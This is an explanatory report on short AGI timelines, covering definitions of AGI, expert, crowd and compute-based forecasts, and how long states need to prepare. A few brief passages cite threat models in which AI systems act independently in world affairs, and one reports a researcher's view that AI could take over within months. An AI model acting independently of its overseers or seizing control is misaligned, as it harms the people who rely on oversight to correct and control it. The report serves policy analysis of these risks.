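# Short AGI Timelines and the Time States Have to Prepare

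## What the short-timeline argument says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no agreement on exactly what would meet that definition or when AI will meet it, but many governments, laboratories and research institutes now plan as though AGI may be five to ten years away. According to the short-timeline argument, if AGI is that close, a state that wants to be ready has to start preparing before anyone can be sure AGI is coming, because armed forces, welfare systems and ministries change slowly.

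The European Commission has made a version of this argument about the EU budget. In May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected this to happen in 2026. She complained that the budget was too rigid. Negotiators had designed it in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90 percent of it from the start, less than 4 percent was flexible, and investments took years to materialize.

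In November 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that more than 70 scientists had asked von der Leyen to retract the forecast as "AI hype" from technology companies. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the signatories at more than 200 and criticised the Commission for relying on the views of American chief executives. One problem is that the forecast included no test for "approach human reasoning", so nobody could have shown it to be right or wrong when 2026 arrived. Ministers still talk this way. In October 2026 the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and called for swift action.

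Believing that AGI is near doesn't settle what to do about it. In September 2026 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* that she wanted to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks.

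### Where the bar sits

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the research institute RAND's synthesis of the forecasting literature. Language models largely drafted it, and human researchers directed and checked the work. It defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's founding charter. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how much "most" is. On a loose reading, a system that handled 60 percent of paid cognitive work would qualify even if it were useless at the rest.

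Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another, following an older survey, as machines matching an ordinary person in most occupations. The first standard is much harder to meet, since a single difficult task could delay it for decades. AI could meet the second while still failing at whole professions.

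*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports on the institute's regular survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, uses a more exact test. To count as AGI, an AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also be available to buy and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

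*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also uses the 90th percentile, here of skilled adults, but across "a wide range" of non-physical tasks and with no condition about price or sale. Two definitions that both use the 90th percentile can therefore describe systems that might arrive years apart.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than their median date for high-level machine intelligence. A planner who takes a date from one source and a definition from another can be wrong by decades.

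### Timelines, medians and three different dates

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined milestone. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2032, 50 percent by the end of 2040 and 75 percent by the end of 2060. Her median is 2040, which means she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year. People often misread such a median as a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. At the end of 2026, her median is fourteen years away, but she sees a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives within six. For a government deciding whether to start a slow project, that earlier chance may matter more than the median.

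Some medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then in which year they expect this if it happens at all. If someone answers 80 percent and gives a median year of 2040, they think the chance of agreement by 2040 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so their unconditional median is later than 2040. The question also asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first does.

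Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people have worked it into widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. The gaps between these stages can be long, as when American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. They can also be short. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

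Different parts of a government need to plan around different dates. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale. A labour ministry can watch wages and layoffs and has more time to react, though it can't set up an unemployment scheme in the week layoffs start. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

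### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four claims:

1. AGI is likely within about ten years.
2. AGI would greatly change the power of states.
3. Preparing for it takes years.
4. Starting early costs less than being late.

If all four hold, states should start now. Any one of them could be false.

AGI would be unlikely within ten years if AI progress stalled. Sarma and colleagues list what could stall it: a technical plateau, shortages of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. A more basic objection is that AGI isn't a single threshold. AI has improved unevenly, and a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering every task stays coherent however uneven the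 progress. That is true, but under such a definition AGI arrives only when AI can do the hardest task, and governments may feel the effects long before then.

The claim about likelihood is also stronger than many of the argument's supporters need. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) ask only whether near-term AGI is plausible and consequential enough for Europe to treat it as a serious planning scenario. Defence ministries likewise draw up full plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is probable.

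The best-known statement on state power is the testimony that Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He said AGI might suddenly give someone a "wonder weapon", upset military balances, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, or act independently in world affairs, and that the race for it might itself cause a conflict.

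The premise would be false if every major state got AGI at about the same time and gained about as much from it, or if power still depended mainly on things that cognitive work can't quickly supply, such as shipyards and soldiers. Negele and colleagues report that experts disagree about how far AGI would alter existing power structures. But a state that doubts the premise could still have reason to prepare. Two of Mitre's five problems, amateurs with dangerous weapons and AI systems acting on their own, would threaten everyone even if the balance of power between states didn't change.

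The most ordinary of the four claims is that preparation takes years. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining capacity, portable benefits and the fiscal room for better unemployment insurance all need years of legislative and administrative work. Enforcing a law may take longer than passing it. Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them, and that Britain created an inspectorate only in 1833, with four inspectors. Procedure causes delays even in an emergency. A key American meeting on authorising a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice may be part of the reason.

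But states can move quickly when they are frightened. In the speech where she complained about slow funding, von der Leyen also described how the EU had turned a safety buffer in its budget into an emergency tool to finance the recovery and energy security. The premise that states are slow to prepare therefore looks weak if preparing for AGI is mostly a matter of finding money, but the pandemic response is less reassuring if the work is mostly training people and building things.

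The premise would also fail if AI could do most of the preparing. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in part, but they object that some of the problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them, and that the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions will still limit how quickly decisions can be made.

Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against the remaining claim, which is about costs. If AGI turns out to be decades away, a government that started early will still have testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring systems that are useful anyway. But money spent on a speculative future is not available for present problems. Premature rules can also favour large incumbents over start-ups and discourage research, and these harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that nobody pursued.

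A little arithmetic shows what the two sides are arguing about. Let *C* be the net cost of starting a measure now, *L* the loss that the measure would prevent if it were ready in time, and *p* the chance that waiting would make it late. Starting now is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If early action costs €1 billion and would prevent a loss of €50 billion, a 2 percent chance is enough to break even. People who favour early action therefore don't need a confident forecast. Their critics are suspicious because a large enough estimate of the loss, *L*, can justify almost any spending, a weakness that Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

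The premise fails for measures that are expensive and worthless if AGI comes late. It also fails for measures that bring the danger closer, as a military crash programme would if it set off the race that Mitre warned about. The premise is therefore hard to accept or reject as a whole, and a government has to check whether it holds for each measure.

### The preparation window

Ten years is only a short time in comparison with how long the job takes. The lead time of a measure is the number of years between a state's decision to prepare and the point at which the preparation works. The preparation window is the time left in which the state can start and still finish before AGI arrives:

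preparation window = years until AGI arrives − lead time.

Suppose AGI will arrive in five to ten years and a measure has a lead time of seven years. If AGI arrives in five years, the window is 5 − 7 = −2 years, so the state should have started two years ago. If it arrives in ten, the window is 10 − 7 = 3 years, so the state can wait three years. Counting from the end of 2026, no one can tell when the latest safe start falls between the end of 2024 and the end of 2029.

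If every date in that five-to-ten-year range is equally likely, a state that starts today and finishes in year seven has a 60 percent chance of being on time. Each year of delay lowers that chance by 20 points, so a state that waits three years has no chance. Shortening the work by a year helps as much as starting a year sooner, so a state that starts today and needs only six years has an 80 percent chance. Governments have rather more control over their own procedures than over the arrival date, which they can do little to change.

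Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest credible timelines, much of the preparation they recommend would not be finished in time, and they call this a reason for urgency. But urgency alone doesn't help with a seven-year project if AGI is three years away. Their more useful advice is to prioritize what a state can do quickly.

The window also depends on which of the three dates a measure must be ready by. Suppose AGI first exists in a laboratory six years from now and begins to affect jobs four years later. A cyber-defence programme that takes seven years and is needed by the first date would be a year late even if it started today. A retraining system that takes just as long, but is not needed until jobs are affected, could start three years from now.

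The time to prepare can run out before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that AI may become dangerous in fields such as cybersecurity before it is general by any definition. If a rival got far enough ahead there, it might be able to carry out what Mitre called "a splendid first cyber strike", and a defence finished afterwards would be of little use. The deadline is whichever comes first, AGI or the point at which the rival's lead becomes irreversible. If that point is four years away, a measure that takes seven years should have begun three years ago, even if AGI is ten years away. It is uncertain whether any lead would be irreversible; Mitre said only that AGI "might" bring a first-mover advantage.

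Short timelines could also leave too little time for diplomacy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A government has much more reason to sign one while it doesn't know who will be ahead than after it learns it is winning.

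## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

As of late 2026, published median dates for AGI, or for something close to it, range from 2027 to about 2050. Some forecasters survey experts, some pool the guesses of a crowd, and others extend a measured trend until it reaches a level they regard as AGI. Most groups now give much earlier dates than they did in 2022, but two of the best-known moved their dates later during 2025 before moving them earlier again in 2026.

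### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys go to people who have published at the main AI conferences. Respondents give years or probabilities for a milestone, and the organisers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The best-known series covers high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, with ChatGPT released in between. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the same two surveys.

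The 2023 respondents also saw a 25 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups' forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But their median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5 percent. A machine that beats people at every task can do AI research, so the second figure ought to be at least as high as the first. The combined forecast also depends on how the organisers analyse the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that taking the median of the respondents' curves changes it a lot, while fitting more flexible curves hardly changes it.

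More than 1,000 researchers answered a newer survey in December 2024, and the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An error this large on one question doesn't prove that the same people are wrong about AGI, but it is a good reason not to plan around the 2047 date.

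### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel about once a month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction, mainly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the first three rounds, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

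The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the institute's strict definition of AGI, which sets a 90th-percentile standard and a cost limit. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

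Those years hold only if AGI arrives by 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80 percent chance that it does gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panel's expectations for AI have risen. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8, the experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters' expectations have risen considerably since 2022, when a group of 33 gave AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048, though under a different definition.

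### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines probability distributions submitted by the public into a community forecast. About 1,900 people have answered its main AGI question. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for AGI's arrival was November 2030, with a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. For a weaker standard of general AI, the median was September 2027.

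In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2025, the median forecast on the site's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. A year later the median had moved to 2033, but it has since moved earlier and is now only seven months later than it was in early 2025.

The question defines AGI oddly. 80,000 Hours points out that the definition requires robotics skills, which lag behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do every office job and still fail. But it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Forecasters choose whether to answer, and they seem unusually interested in AI.

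### Compute models and extrapolated trends

A compute-based model treats AGI as something that a large enough training effort will produce. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a milestone needs *R* times as much effective compute as today's best system, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

years until the milestone = log *R* / log *g*.

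If the milestone requires a thousandfold increase (*R* = 1,000) and growth is tenfold a year (*g* = 10), reaching it takes three years. A millionfold increase would take six years at the same rate. If growth slows to threefold a year, the thousandfold increase takes a little over six years. Forecasters can measure past growth fairly well, but *R* is largely a guess. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the central estimates of such models in the 2030s.

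The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to pin down *R* using observable milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures for new models, to estimate when this would happen. A time horizon is the length of task an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for the Automated Coder milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

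In August 2026 the group added a method it prefers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for this excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

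The starting uplift is disputed. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because AI enthusiasts avoided the study. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the result by only a year, but if the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030.

### From *AI 2027* to the November forecast

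The same group produced the most widely discussed short-timeline forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI fully automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The story has two endings, a race and a slowdown. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later.

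By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Their August medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland was still very unsure, and gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

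Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their predicted dates much earlier. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

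They tried several ways of extending recent trends:

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing research directions, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

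The agreement among these results is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. The full model had also assigned less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration as large as METR's estimate implied, and the group hasn't worked out why. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

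*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records other reactions to the same news. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Many others remain sceptical. The revisions all followed one report, so they shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence.

### What laboratory leaders expect

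When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has since shortened his forecast. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

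Hassabis's forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. In February 2026, he proposed a test that demands more than most office jobs do: give an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901, and see whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

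Leaders of AI labs see the next generation of models before outsiders do. They also use their predictions to raise money, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom run companies trying to build it.

The main current forecasts, with the older researcher survey for comparison, are these:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
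| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better or cheaper at every task | Early 2030s | 2047 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if panellists agree by 2100 that it exists | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | – | 2047 | – |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
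| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | – | Late 2028 to late 2029 (not stated as a median) | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows down | – | 2027 | – |

### Why informed groups differ by two decades

Part of the gap exists because the groups are forecasting different things. A superhuman AI researcher has to master one occupation, while AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it has to master every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and within a cost limit, and most of a panel must agree that it exists. A system in 2030 that could do all the work but cost twenty times as much as people would not meet the institute's definition.

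Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is in most respects a harder standard than the institute's 90 percent of tasks, yet the date is twenty years earlier. The survey had no cost limit, but it also drew different respondents. People who answer a voluntary survey about fast AI progress tend to expect it, while an institute that recruits economists and geopolitical forecasters gets more people who have seen other technologies fall short of expectations. The difference in respondents doesn't account for all the disagreement either. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

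Asking about the same milestone in different words can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years, more than two years of news might justify. The date of the survey matters too, at least for people who follow AI closely. The institute's panel finished answering in May 2026, six months before METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

Forecasters may disagree most about AI research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI. Suppose two forecasters agree about what AI can do today and agree that AGI is 20 years away at the historical rate of progress. One expects the rate to stay the same and forecasts AGI in 2046. The other expects AI to speed up its own development so that the rate doubles every two years. That would fit 20 years' worth of progress into about six years, so she forecasts AGI in late 2032, about 14 years earlier.

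There is little evidence on how much experts expect automated AI research to accelerate progress. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of this question, but only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part. METR ran the survey because people who accepted the same measurements disagreed about what those measurements implied.

Some groups also attach conditions to their forecasts. The institute's median year excludes cases where AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's excludes cases where governments or companies deliberately slow down. Both therefore give an earlier date than an unconditional forecast would.

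### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, but older forecasts have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The researchers' 2023 estimate of 2047 and the panel's 2026 estimate of 2050 were both 24 years ahead. Both fall in the range that people have been choosing for decades, though that doesn't make either date wrong.

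Shorter-range predictions are a better test of current groups of forecasters, and most of those about AI's capabilities have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

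The panel's longer forecast on the same measure also looks slow. Its median forecasts were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which implies doubling roughly every three years, whereas Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months. Comparing medians from two questions exaggerates the conflict somewhat but doesn't fully explain it.

Todd, who is on the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd underestimated it too. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent in September. He was closer on the economy. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

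Company leaders erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent public predictions, had resolved five predictions by September, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The scorecard selects the most prominent claims, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, just like one that is still false years later.

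Todd found that what leaders promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. If AGI also took one to three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis gave, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. However, nobody has tested that rule over periods of several years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have checked its predictions against events in unusual detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, and their group put it at 70 to 90 percent in August.

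Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures and faster on others. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as predicted, while its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In February 2026, AI's speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario's schedule. By November, if METR is right, it was five months ahead.

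At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the predicted pace throughout, but the forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later. The grading also covers mostly the early, easier part of the scenario, and predicting a benchmark score six months ahead is a different skill from predicting when AI will replace a whole research department.

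Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and the AI Futures Project both found that forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted benchmark results well, but the forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue by about half. AI may soon make better forecasts than any of these groups. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, which settle soon and have many precedents. Researchers don't yet know how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

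### Where "five to ten years" now sits

A forecast of five to ten years, counted from the end of 2026, puts the arrival of AGI between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. When Hassabis used to give that forecast, governments could treat it as an industry leader's optimism. It is now in the middle of the published range, later than the Metaculus median and the forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Hassabis, but earlier than the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

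Few of these forecasters, however, would choose five to ten years from now as the most likely period for AGI to arrive. The Metaculus crowd thinks AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive before the end of 2031, and gives it less than a 25 percent chance of arriving between then and the end of 2036. The panel gives AGI less than a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2037. A government that plans for five to ten years is averaging the views of two groups that disagree, since the Metaculus crowd favors an earlier date and the panel a later one.

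Forecasts from Metaculus, the laboratory leaders and the AI Futures Project therefore support the claim that AGI is *likely* within ten years, but those of the most carefully selected panel do not. Recent forecasting errors are some reason to move the panel's dates earlier for what AI can do in a laboratory. They are a much weaker reason to move the dates for the question the panel actually answered, which also depends on price, sale to the public and success in every office occupation. A defence ministry therefore has more reason than a labour ministry to plan around the earlier dates.

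## Arguments that AGI will arrive within ten years

Most forecasts of AGI within ten years are based on three trends. Companies put much more computing power and money into AI every year, AI agents complete increasingly long tasks, and AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. People who accept all three trends still disagree about how long the trends will last and whether they lead to AGI.

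### Growing inputs

A language model learns by predicting text, and its average prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it with more computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. A developer can therefore train a few small models and use the results to predict fairly well how a much larger one will do. Sarma and colleagues give two more reasons to treat inputs as evidence: growth in compute follows from the economics of hardware, and investors lose money if they are wrong.

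*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Recent figures are less certain, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Outsiders guess that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring of 2026. If so, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3, which is close to the older trend.

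Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though anything from five to fourteen months fitted their data. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, it means effective compute grows about elevenfold a year.

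Revenue has grown quickly enough to pay for this so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, made up a rising share of the total. Todd didn't know whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it accounted for most of the revenue.

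The spending trend can't last ten years. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, one run would cost about $80 billion five years later, which a few very large companies might be able to pay. Ten years later it would cost $6.3 trillion, about a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Physical limits may slow the growth sooner. Growth in inputs will therefore probably have slowed by 2036 if AGI hasn't arrived, so it is better evidence for AGI by the early 2030s than for AGI in 2036.

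The weakest step in the argument is the one from prediction error to useful work. A scaling law predicts the error of a model trained with a hundred times more compute, but nobody knows how low the error has to be before the model can run a project or manage a hospital. Benchmarks are only a partial guide. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data. METR's time horizons come closer to measuring useful work.

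### Longer tasks

METR starts by paying skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success. In simplified form, the curve is

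chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

A horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A 50 percent horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour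 task done a thousand times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, or about six and a half months, but recent growth was faster. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers had made quick gains by spending a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and couldn't keep raising that share for long.

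The slowdown had not come by November. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

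The May 2026 result for Mythos Preview, a horizon of 3.1 hours, is a more cautious starting point because it uses the 80 percent standard. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. The horizon would reach a work-month in 23 months if it doubles every four months, and in 40 months if it doubles every seven.

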